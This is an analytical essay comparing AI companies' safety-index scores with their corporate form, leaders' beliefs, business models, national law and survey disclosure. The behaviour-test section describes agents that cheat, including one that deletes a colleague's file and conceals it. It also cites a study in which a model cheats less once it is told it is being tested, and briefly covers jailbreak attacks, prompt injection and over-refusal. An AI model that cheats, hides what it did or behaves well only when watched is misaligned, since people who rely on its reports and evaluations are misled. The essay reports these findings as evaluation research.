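Corporate form and leaders' beliefs both match the ratings well because Anthropic and OpenAI, which score high, are mission-bound and have leaders who take catastrophic risk seriously. Their scores therefore can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. A mission-bound company run by someone who dismisses catastrophic risk would be very informative, but FLI rates no such company.

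Testing form against belief depends on companies with a worried leader but no legal mission. Under the broad coding, these are Google DeepMind and xAI, leaving Z.ai aside for now. Comparing their scores with those of the mission-bound companies gives a rough estimate of what form adds when leaders are already worried, and comparing them with the remaining companies gives a similarly rough estimate of what belief adds without a protective form.

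Google DeepMind and xAI, however, have very different scores. The table below uses the four-domain averages from the letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI together average 2.11, and the five companies with neither a legal mission nor a worried leader average 0.46.

| Worried leader, no legal mission | Apparent effect of form | Apparent effect of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind only | 0.3 | 1.4 |
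| xAI only | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If Google DeepMind is the only comparison company, belief explains most of the difference and form adds little. If xAI is used instead, belief explains none of it. Averaging the two describes neither company, and adding one more company would change the estimates substantially. With Z.ai included, for example, they become 1.2 for form and 0.5 for belief.

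xAI arguably deserves more weight, because the belief hypothesis is about leaders who can act on their beliefs, and Musk has far more control over xAI than Hassabis has over Google DeepMind.

There are also reasons to give it less. Musk has unusual views on what makes AI safe, so xAI's score may be evidence about a different belief from the one the other leaders hold. xAI was also the only one of the nine companies to stop answering FLI's survey, though it had answered every earlier edition. Some of its low score may therefore reflect what reviewers couldn't see.

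Google DeepMind's good score might come from Hassabis's beliefs, or from the resources and research tradition of a very large company. On balance, the comparison counts against the simplest version of the belief hypothesis, that a leader's fear of catastrophe is enough to make a company safe. It doesn't show that corporate form explains the scores instead, because Google DeepMind gets most of the way to OpenAI's score without any legal mission.

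### Tests of how models behave

Testing the models directly avoids the circularity, because a developer's charter and its chief executive's speeches don't count towards the score. Two sets of results come from Stanford's HELM project, which runs the same tests on many companies' models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports scores on a test of the risks named in government regulations and company policies. OpenAI's model scored 0.93 out of 1 and Anthropic's 0.90, followed by Alibaba at 0.79, Google DeepMind at 0.74, Meta at 0.71, Z.ai at 0.55, DeepSeek at 0.48 and xAI at 0.40.

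The mission-bound pair is again on top, and a pair picked at random from the eight companies would be there 1 time in 28. The narrow belief group does equally well, with only 2 of the 56 possible groups of three ranking at least as high, even though Alibaba's model beat Google DeepMind's. The broad belief group does badly because xAI is in last place, and 17 of the 70 possible groups of four, or 24%, rank at least as high. Including Z.ai raises that to 39%.

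The other HELM test separates companies less clearly. *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports averages from 0.98 for OpenAI to 0.84 for xAI, with Anthropic at 0.97 and Google DeepMind and Meta at 0.91. Four of the test's five parts are so easy that every model scored at least 0.92. Nearly all the gap between the mission-bound companies and Google DeepMind comes from the fifth part, HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists requests for harmful help. OpenAI scored 0.98 on it and Google DeepMind scored 0.65.

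These HELM tests contain no items on form or belief, but they aren't independent of the index, because FLI's reviewers see the results when they grade Current Harms. The tests also provide a small check on whether reviewers favour Anthropic. OpenAI's model did slightly better on both in November 2025, yet Anthropic has the better grade in the July 2026 index. Reviewers may have favoured Anthropic, or they may have marked OpenAI down for lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for users' suicides.

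Newer tests, such as Gray Swan's cheating test, come from groups with no part in the index. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The test has 25 scenarios of this kind, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

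The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, although one model from xAI and one from Google DeepMind did even worse.

The most useful comparison is between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, because all four have worried leaders under the broad coding but differ in corporate form. The table also includes preliminary scores out of 100 from EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*. Where a test covers several models from one company, the table shows the best reported result.

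| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM AIR, higher is better | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| HELM Safety, higher is better | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| EuroSafeAI, higher is better | 81 | 76 | 73 | 71 |
| FAR.AI's attacks on safeguards | Held | Held | Broke | Broke |
| Gray Swan's cheating rate, lower is better | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 50.9% |

The two mission-bound companies take the top two places in every comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a reliable attack in FAR.AI's test at $14,000 or more for either company's model and less than $300 for the others. These results are better evidence that safety ratings follow corporate form than anything in FLI's scores, because they hold one measure of belief constant and include no marks for governance.

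These results are still weak evidence. Four companies can form only six pairs, so the mission-bound pair would rank highest by chance one time in six. Using five tests doesn't lower that chance much, because a developer whose model resists one kind of misuse will usually do well on similar tests. More tests of the same four companies can measure the differences between their models more precisely, but can't establish that corporate form causes them.

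The pattern also has exceptions. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. The gaps in EuroSafeAI's scores are small, and one of OpenAI's models scores 71, the same as xAI's best.

Differences within a company are a more serious problem for both hypotheses. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although the company had the same owners and leaders for both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as its Claude Opus 5.5 and more often than Gemini 4 Neon. Something that varies from model to model, such as the training method or the effort put into a release, must have a large effect on these results. Form or belief could still influence how consistently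 a company makes that effort, but comparing one model per company could easily mislead.

Some models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. With the same change, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

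peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result is right, Anthropic's low rate in Gray Swan's test may partly reflect its model's ability to detect when it is being watched. The same could be true of OpenAI's even lower rate, though peralice's result doesn't show that.

The newest behaviour test is the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. It combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Refusing harmful requests carries more weight, but answering harmless ones also counts, so a model can't win by refusing everything. One of the five evaluations uses common tricks to try to get around a model's refusals.

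The index has an advantage over FLI's here because it depends less on the raters' outlook on existential risk. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, with advice from businesses including Microsoft and NVIDIA, and left out matters of judgment such as bias. A company led by a sceptic has as much reason to block requests for child abuse material as one led by Amodei. But this also means that a high score is only indirect evidence of how a company would handle the extreme risks that leaders disagree about.

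Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters the developers have added. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, as a determined attacker would. This is a realistic measure of what people could do with each model, but it makes the index a poor test of the effects of corporate form or leaders' beliefs when only one of the two companies releases open weights.

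## Business model, country and disclosure as other explanations

Apart from corporate form and leaders' beliefs, the nine companies differ in whether they release open weights, what they sell and to whom, which governments they answer to, and how much they tell graders. Any of these differences could raise or lower a score. The table lists the companies by rank and describes them as they were when FLI graded them in June 2026.

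| Company | Owner's country | Main income | Best model's weights | Answered survey | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Business customers | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | ChatGPT subscriptions, then businesses | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | Parent's advertising, then cloud | Closed | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | Advertising | Closed | Yes | Yes |
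| Z.ai | China | Businesses and public bodies | Open | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Cloud services for businesses | Closed | No | No |
| xAI | US | Subscriptions and the social network X | Closed | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | Paid access to models, founder's hedge fund | Open | No | No |
| Mistral | France | Businesses and governments | Open | No | No |

### Business customers and consumers

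A bank that builds a customer-service tool on another company's model takes on some of the risk that the model will misbehave. It may therefore pay more for a model whose developer can document how it was tested. Stelling and colleagues say such customers can use safety ratings, because the customers may inherit the developer's legal liability. Artificial Analysis launched its new safety index partly to help decision-makers choose between models.

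Business customers get some protections that the public doesn't. All nine companies train their models by default on what ordinary users type, according to FLI, but OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt at least some of their business customers.

The income figures are incomplete. According to press reports in late 2025, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers and about 70% of OpenAI's came from individual users. Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024 and about 75% of Alphabet's, but neither company separately reports revenue from its AI models. The clearest figure from 2026 is for Mistral, which gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence work.

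Anthropic fits the idea that business customers make a company safer, but the other companies that sell mainly to organisations do not. Anthropic, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have an average rank of 5.25, slightly worse than the 5 expected of companies picked at random. OpenAI came second but earns most of its money from consumers. Cohere, which sells almost entirely to businesses, has the lowest score in SaferAI's ratings.

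One reason may be that some business customers want the developer to vouch for the model, while others want to run it themselves, with no foreign supplier able to interfere. Mistral sells to the second group. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said of military customers in May 2026 that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". A company can do well with such customers without publishing much about safety.

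There is better evidence that consumer products lower a score. In FLI's list of major incidents, the entries for OpenAI and Google mostly concern members of the public, including lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides. Court filings alleged that Zuckerberg approved letting minors use romantic chatbots despite staff warnings, which Meta disputes. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. Anthropic's two entries, neither of which involved an ordinary consumer, are a spying campaign that used its coding tool against about thirty organisations and the reported link to the air strike in Iran.

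The list gives no rate of harm per user, so it favours companies with few consumers. This could account for part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but not most of it. Allowing for rounding, the gap between their Current Harms grades accounts for 0.07 to 0.17 of Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38, and those grades also reflect benchmark results and military work.

### Open weights

One indicator in the index covers how well a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new examples). The developer's filters keep running if customers fine-tune the model on its platform, but not if they have the weights. FLI found no tamper-resistant protection on the open models of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

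This indicator has little direct effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighed the nine Current Harms indicators equally, the difference between an A+ and an F on this one would change the overall score by 0.08, whereas Mistral trails Google DeepMind by 1.68.

Open weights also make it harder to score well on other parts of the ratings. OpenAI could withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, but Mistral can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the malicious users they catch, but a developer can't see how people use a model on their own computers.

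However, graders can give credit for some benefits of openness. The privacy indicator covers whether customers can run a company's best model privately, and another indicator covers outside researchers' access to models. DeepSeek releases even intermediate versions saved during training, while Anthropic reserves deeper access for a small number of testing partners. Researchers' access counts towards the Existential Safety grade, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all still got an F there.

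The three companies that release the weights of their best models rank fifth, eighth and ninth. Of the 84 possible groups of three companies, four (4.8%) rank at least as low on average. Open weights therefore match low rankings fairly well, but Alibaba Cloud and xAI keep their best models closed and still rank below Z.ai, one of the three. Open weights also can't explain any differences among the top four companies, which all keep their best models closed.

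### Answering the survey

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. Five companies picked at random would do so 0.8% of the time (1 in 126). The corresponding figures are 2.8% for the mission-bound companies and 1.2% for the narrow belief group. Part of the difference comes from group size, but survey response also fits the positions of Meta and Z.ai, which neither corporate form nor the narrow coding explains.

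The pattern depends on the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, and is worth up to 0.07 if reviewers weighted the indicators equally. Without that credit, Z.ai might have come sixth.

Changes since the previous edition provide a further test. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was then the only American company that didn't respond. It ranked sixth of eight, while xAI, which did respond, ranked fourth. By July 2026, Meta had started responding and risen to fourth, while xAI had stopped and fallen to seventh.

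Two other scorecards make a survey effect more plausible. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which rely on public information, both had Meta slightly ahead of xAI in July 2025. The index put xAI ahead when only xAI was answering its survey, and Meta ahead once only Meta was. But Meta also published a more detailed safety framework in April 2026, and xAI had the scandal over Grok's images. DeepSeek's grade fell from a D to an F, just as xAI's did, although DeepSeek hadn't answered the survey either time.

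A company can raise its grade by answering the survey, because reviewers then learn about practices they would otherwise miss. Meta, for example, described its unpublished whistleblowing policy to FLI. Z.ai said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had practised its emergency response, and reviewers praised its arrangements for incidents. The grading sheet appears to print Z.ai's answers under Alibaba Cloud too, which didn't respond to the survey, so Alibaba may also have got credit for them.

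Answering FLI's questions can also expose a weakness. OpenAI said that it had no written policy of telling outside authorities if a model exceeded the company's limit for acceptable risk, and FLI now recommends that it commit to doing so. A company that would have to give many such answers has a reason to stay silent. Companies that answer may therefore get better grades because their practices are better, not because they answered.

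Tests that outsiders run on the models help distinguish these possibilities, because a company can't improve its result by filling in a form. The table shows the results FLI gave reviewers in 2026. The last column averages six tests that the Center for AI Safety collected, including tests of whether a model lies under pressure and how well it resists malicious instructions. Meta's new model had no results.

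| Company | Answered survey | HELM Safety | HELM AIR | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | No | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

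The four companies that answered average 0.90 on HELM Safety and the others average 0.83, or 0.88 without Mistral. In the index, the same four average more than three times the score of the four that didn't answer. This suggests that much of the gap in the index comes from what companies document and disclose, although HELM Safety can't detect a missing whistleblowing policy or a weak plan for future models.

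The newer results also weaken some of the evidence for corporate form. In November 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on both HELM tests. By May 2026 Alibaba led one and Z.ai the other. Z.ai's lead may partly reflect excessive caution, since HELM AIR measures how often a model refuses. Its model scored only 0.46 on a separate test that also penalises refusing harmless requests. Alibaba's model scored 0.97 on that test, so excessive caution can't explain its result. The mission-bound companies still lead on the Center for AI Safety's tests by a clear margin.

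### Country and law

The five US-owned companies rank first, second, third, fourth and seventh. Of the 126 possible groups of five, 4 rank at least as high on average. The US-owned companies are also the only ones with a published safety framework. A company without one can still get a little credit for signing voluntary commitments, but none of the other four companies got more than a D- for Safety Frameworks.

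California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could raise the scores of American companies whatever their corporate form or their leaders' beliefs. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

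Anthropic wrote its *Frontier Compliance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and it shows how the law can improve a document. It covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, figures that also appear in SB 53. Raters often complain that frameworks lack numbers like these. The law would have required something similar from a company whose chief executive thought the subject overblown.

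The law can't explain why American companies have frameworks, because all five had published one before it took effect. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they had also promised to do so. Nor does the law explain the wide differences among these companies, since Anthropic has a B- for its framework and xAI a D under the same law. It better explains the fuller versions that appeared in early 2026, which FLI links to approaching American and European deadlines.

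China's national rules for AI companies mostly cover content, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated material. No binding rule requires companies to assess extreme risks. Penalties can be heavier than California's, at up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The rules can also raise companies' scores. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a "yes" for watermarking AI-generated text because China requires it to be labelled. Only Google DeepMind gets a "yes" among the other six companies.

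Chinese companies may do safety work for their regulator that the public never sees. FLI briefed reviewers on Chinese law to make the comparison fairer, and suggested that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why these companies make few voluntary commitments. But reviewers still can't assess work that isn't disclosed to them. The three Chinese companies rank fifth, sixth and eighth, which fits an explanation based on country, although Alibaba's test results suggest that its models are safer than its overall grade implies.

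### Why Mistral is a difficult case

Mistral is based in the EU, which has the most demanding AI law, yet it ranks last. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but ranks fourth, above Mistral, so signing the code is a poor predictor of a company's overall score.

Publication rules may explain part of Mistral's result. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires signatories to supply them to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could therefore have a framework that satisfies European officials and still get an F from reviewers who have never seen it. The F would then reflect a failure of disclosure rather than of safety. But Mistral also promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments,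 and it hasn't done so.

Missing documentation doesn't fully explain the ratings either. Mistral's model has the worst result on all three sets of tests in the table above. It scored 0.47 on HarmBench, compared with 0.99 for Alibaba's model. Customers may add their own safeguards, as Mistral argues, but the model they start with resists misuse poorly.

Mistral is therefore little help in choosing between the explanations, because all of them except the one about business customers predict a low score for it.

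### Money, staff and the most capable models

Testing models and studying their risks takes money and skilled people, so richer companies might be able to do more. The size of their safety teams would be a useful measure, but only Z.ai gave FLI a headcount, of ten or more technical staff working on immediate product safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes.

Published research is a rough substitute. From 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic published 46 pieces of safety research relevant to extreme risks, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The other four companies published none. The companies rank in a similar order in the index, partly because its reviewers see these figures when they grade Existential Safety.

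Wealth alone doesn't explain the differences. Meta has far more money than Anthropic and published a fifth as much. Google DeepMind gives outside safety researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, while FLI found no comparable programme at Meta. A lack of money is a more plausible excuse for Mistral or DeepSeek.

Having the most capable models may matter more. A developer whose model can find serious flaws in widely used software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026, has to decide immediately who may use it. Developers with weaker models can delay that decision and have fewer dangerous abilities to test for. They also get less attention from lawmakers and reporters.

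Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest models and hold the top three places. They are also the three companies whose chief executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, so capability fits the ranking exactly as well as the narrow belief coding does. DeepSeek, whose model was outside the top ten when FLI chose its companies, ranks eighth. xAI is again an exception, because its models are competitive but it received an F.

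### Comparing companies that are otherwise similar

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are all American-owned, keep their best models closed, publish frameworks and answered the survey. Their scores still range from 2.66 to 1.32, so these shared characteristics can't be the whole explanation.

Among the four companies, the two mission-bound ones rank highest, which would happen by chance one time in six. The three whose chief executives signed the extinction statement hold the top three places, which would happen by chance one time in four. These rankings are consistent with both hypotheses, but the evidence for each is much weaker than it looked across all nine companies.

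Differences in business model could also explain these four companies' scores. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from AI, while Google DeepMind and Meta depend on advertising businesses that could survive an unsuccessful model. A serious failure might therefore frighten Anthropic's managers more than Meta's, whatever their charters or beliefs. Dependence on AI can't be enough to make a company safe, since Mistral and DeepSeek also depend on it. But among these four, the two companies that depend on AI are also the two with a legal mission, so comparing their scores can't separate the effects of these factors.

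### Whether founders choose the business model

Comparing only companies with similar business models removes part of the effect of founders' beliefs on safety ratings if founders chose those models because of what they believe about AI. The comparison is fairer if they had other reasons.

Anthropic's refusal to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party is some evidence of choice. The company gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue and presents the decision as part of defending democracies. Beliefs can also influence whether a company releases open weights. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, as Mensch does, has less reason to worry about losing control of a model. Zuckerberg recommended open models as the safer approach in 2024, but a year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would need to be careful about what it released.

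Z.ai is a counterexample, because Zhang Peng signed a call to ban superintelligence and his company releases the weights of its best model. Open weights help a lesser-known company win users from American rivals, which may be reason enough to release them. Luck also played a large part in OpenAI's consumer business. The company released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview and didn't expect it to become so popular. Altman's beliefs don't explain why OpenAI had so many users, though they may have influenced what it did with them.

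## What happened to scores when form or leadership changed

Anthropic and Meta differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show which difference matters. Following one company over time avoids much of this problem. In both 2025 and 2026, Meta was based in the same country, had the same controlling shareholder and relied mainly on advertising for income. If its score rose after it hired a new head of AI, its dependence on advertising can't be the reason.

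A new law or a stricter panel of reviewers affects every company's score at once, which can obscure the effect of a change in form or leadership. The usual remedy is to subtract the change in scores at similar companies whose form and leaders stayed the same. If a company's score rises by 0.3 after it adopts a new charter, and similar companies' scores rise by 0.2 in the same months, only 0.1 can be attributed to the charter. Subtraction can't remove the effects of events that affect one company alone, such as a scandal or a decision to stop answering FLI's survey.

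xAI and OpenAI changed their legal form or owner, Meta changed the people in charge of its AI work, and Anthropic weakened a central safety promise while its form and chief executive stayed the same. None of the four replaced its chief executive, so they don't provide the most direct test of the belief hypothesis, in which a sceptic takes over from a worried leader.

### How comparable the four editions are

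The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, the latest in July 2026. None of them covers the period since Anthropic listed its shares.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
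| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 | – |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 | |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | |

The first edition is the hardest to compare with the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had ten governance indicators, including separate ones for a company's structure, board, leadership and mission statement. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has four, one on structure and three on whistleblowing. Form and leadership could therefore affect the governance grade in more ways in 2024.

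FLI has also moved indicators between domains. It graded lobbying under transparency in 2024, under governance in July 2025 and under information sharing from December 2025. A company that had lobbied against safety laws could therefore get a better governance grade in December 2025 without changing anything.

Only four reviewers have taken part in every edition. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined. Suppose four people grade a domain and FLI replaces one of them with someone who grades a full letter lower. The domain score would fall by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04. If the new reviewer graded all six domains that strictly, the overall score would fall by 0.25, more than most of the changes in the last column.

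On average, a company's score moved by 0.48 between the first two editions, 0.26 between the next two and 0.22 between the last two. The most recent comparison is the most reliable, because 35 of the 37 indicators were already in the previous edition. Even in that comparison, a change of 0.2 could easily come from the panel or the method. The next table shows how the domain grades changed between December 2025 and July 2026.

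| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B → C+ | C+ → B- | C+ → B- | D → D+ | B- → B | A- → B+ |
| OpenAI | B → C+ | C- → C | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | C+ → C | B → B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ → C+ | C → C | C+ → C | D → D | C- → C- | C → B- |
| Meta | D → D+ | D+ → D- | D+ → C- | F → F | D → D+ | D- → D+ |
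| Z.ai | D+ → F | D → C- | D- → D- | F → F | D → F | C- → D |
| xAI | D → D- | F → F | D+ → D | F → F | D → F | C → D |
| DeepSeek | D → F | D+ → D- | F → F | F → F | D → F | C- → D- |

### xAI's lost status and new owner

xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status in May 2024. FLI started collecting evidence for its first edition that same month and published it in December, so there is no earlier score to compare with the later ones. These data can't show whether losing the status made xAI less safe.

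The ratings do contain an accidental experiment on the graders. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) described xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation more than a year after it had stopped being one. The report also gave the company a registered purpose that came from an article written by Grok, xAI's chatbot. The mistake about xAI's status is understandable, since the company was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court in May 2025. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) corrected the record.

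Reviewers therefore graded xAI first on evidence that it had a public mission and then on evidence that it did not, while its real form stayed the same. xAI's governance score fell from 1.85 to a D, which covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3. (The domain scores printed in the July 2025 edition confirm that FLI rounds down.) DeepSeek and Z.ai, which FLI listed as ordinary for-profit companies both times, fell from 1.35 to a D. So xAI's governance score fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.8 more than theirs, a difference of 0.03 to 0.13 in the overall score.

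Even that probably overstates how much the benefit corporation label helped xAI's score, because FLI moved lobbying out of the governance domain in the same edition, and reviewers had earlier credited xAI in that domain for Musk's support of SB 1047. Reviewers had also said in July 2025 that xAI hadn't shown how its supposed benefit corporation status led to meaningful safety governance. They seem to give companies little credit for the label alone.

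SpaceX confirmed on February 2, 2026 that it had acquired xAI, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. By July, xAI's score had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65. Neither the form hypothesis nor the belief hypothesis clearly predicts a fall, because Musk controlled both companies and xAI no longer had a legal mission to lose. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that an AI lab's score falls when a larger commercial company absorbs it.

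The domain grades point to other causes. Converted to points, xAI's letter grades fell by a total of 2.6 across the six domains, with 2.0 of that in governance and information sharing. FLI's new indicators on incidents and military use can explain little of the overall drop of 0.52, although reviewers condemned the sexualised images that Grok produced. Both indicators belong to Current Harms, where xAI already had an F. Because an F covers every score below 0.7, a further fall within that grade could account for at most 0.12 of the overall drop.

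xAI's failure to answer the survey probably lowered its information-sharing grade, but it explains the governance grade less well. FLI reused the answers about whistleblowing that xAI had given for the previous edition, and the quality score for its policy stayed at 1.0 out of 10. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's policy scores stayed at zero, and their governance grades also fell from D to F. The panel seems to have become stricter with companies that disclose little about governance. Its members disagreed about how to grade such companies. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers either.

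The takeover may still have affected xAI's score indirectly. FLI sent its survey on April 20, about two months before SpaceX listed its shares, and companies preparing to list are often careful about what they tell outsiders. If that is why xAI didn't reply, the new owner lowered xAI's score by reducing disclosure, which isn't the same as making its models more dangerous.

DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's. FLI listed DeepSeek as a for-profit company in both editions, its founder remained in charge, and it didn't answer the survey either time. A score can therefore fall by half a point without any known change in form, leader or survey response.

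DeepSeek is an imperfect comparison, though, because its score had jumped by 0.65 in the previous edition, when FLI noted that its employees had become more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI. Its fall may simply be a return to its usual level, whereas xAI had scored about 1.2 twice in a row. DeepSeek's scores show how unstable the low scores are but don't explain xAI's fall. Z.ai's score also fell, by 0.24, after the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but it had changed by about twice as much between earlier editions, when the company was still private.

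### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 turned the business from a company that capped investors' returns into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its score rose by 0.21 across the change, from 2.10 in July 2025 to 2.31 in December 2025. The December score counts as the first under the new structure because FLI had already told reviewers about that structure when they graded OpenAI. The next score, in July 2026, was 2.28.

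Other companies' scores rose too. Google DeepMind, whose form didn't change, gained 0.32. The other six companies in both editions gained 0.25 on average, slightly more than OpenAI. But Z.ai and DeepSeek account for most of that average. Without them it is 0.08, which is less than OpenAI gained. The overall score therefore can't show whether OpenAI's new structure helped, because the result depends on which companies are used to estimate how OpenAI would have scored under its old one.

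OpenAI's governance grade rose from 1.7 in July 2025 to a C+, or at least 2.3, in December. In July, reviewers criticised the planned change to a public benefit corporation (PBC) because they thought it would loosen OpenAI's tie to its mission. In December, they judged a PBC better than a pure for-profit corporation. But OpenAI's PBC replaced a capped-profit company, so comparing those two would have been more relevant.

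Google DeepMind's governance score also rose, from 1.0 to at least 1.7. Both it and OpenAI had lost marks in July for lobbying against safety laws, but by December FLI had moved lobbying to another domain. Google DeepMind had started sharing details of its whistleblowing policy as well. OpenAI's better grade is therefore weak evidence that reviewers preferred its new structure, and even weaker evidence that the structure made the company safer.

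The December edition also came too early to show much effect on conduct, because FLI stopped collecting evidence on November 8. The July 2026 edition is more useful. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between the two editions, and Google DeepMind's fell by 0.07. If the new structure changed how carefully OpenAI works, the effect was too small to show up in the index after seven months.

This is weak evidence against the form hypothesis, because the recapitalisation didn't change the most important part of OpenAI's form. The nonprofit still appoints the board, and Altman still runs the company. OpenAI's abandoned plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business would have been a much better test.

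OpenAI's score rose the most, by 0.78, between December 2024 and July 2025, before the recapitalisation and under the same chief executive. Nearly half of the rise came from transparency. OpenAI had declined to take part in the first edition, so FLI lowered its transparency grade by one step, which reduced its overall score by only about 0.05. OpenAI answered the next survey in full. Reviewers also praised it for publishing its whistleblowing policy and a detailed specification of how its models should behave.

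Yet the same reviewers thought OpenAI was becoming less careful in some ways. One wrote in July 2025 that the company had become less focused on safety and had lost most of its safety researchers. Its grade for existential safety fell from a D- to an F. A company's overall score can therefore rise a lot while the work that matters most to people worried about catastrophe gets worse.

### Meta's new AI leadership

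Meta's case comes closest to testing whether a change in leadership affects scores. Alexandr Wang took charge of its superintelligence work in mid-2025, while Zuckerberg kept his voting power and remained chief executive. FLI notes that its July 2025 grades don't reflect Meta's superintelligence announcement, so that month's score of 1.06 is the score before the change. Meta's score rose to 1.10 in December 2025 and 1.32 in July 2026.

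The small initial change doesn't rule out an effect, because a new leader needs time to hire people and rewrite policies. Meta was the only company to improve in the latest edition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost 0.04 on average, so Meta gained about a quarter of a point relative to them. Reviewers said Meta had begun to engage with the risks of advanced AI, and they linked this change in attitude to the leadership reshuffle. This is the best evidence in the four editions that a change in leaders' beliefs can improve a company's rating.

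Some of the improvement may reflect Meta's statements more than its actions. In July 2025 Meta lost marks because its leaders publicly downplayed extreme risks. Leaders' statements count toward the Information Sharing grade, where Meta improved most, from a D- to a D+. A new leader who talks more seriously about catastrophe can raise this grade before the company changes any of its tests or safeguards.

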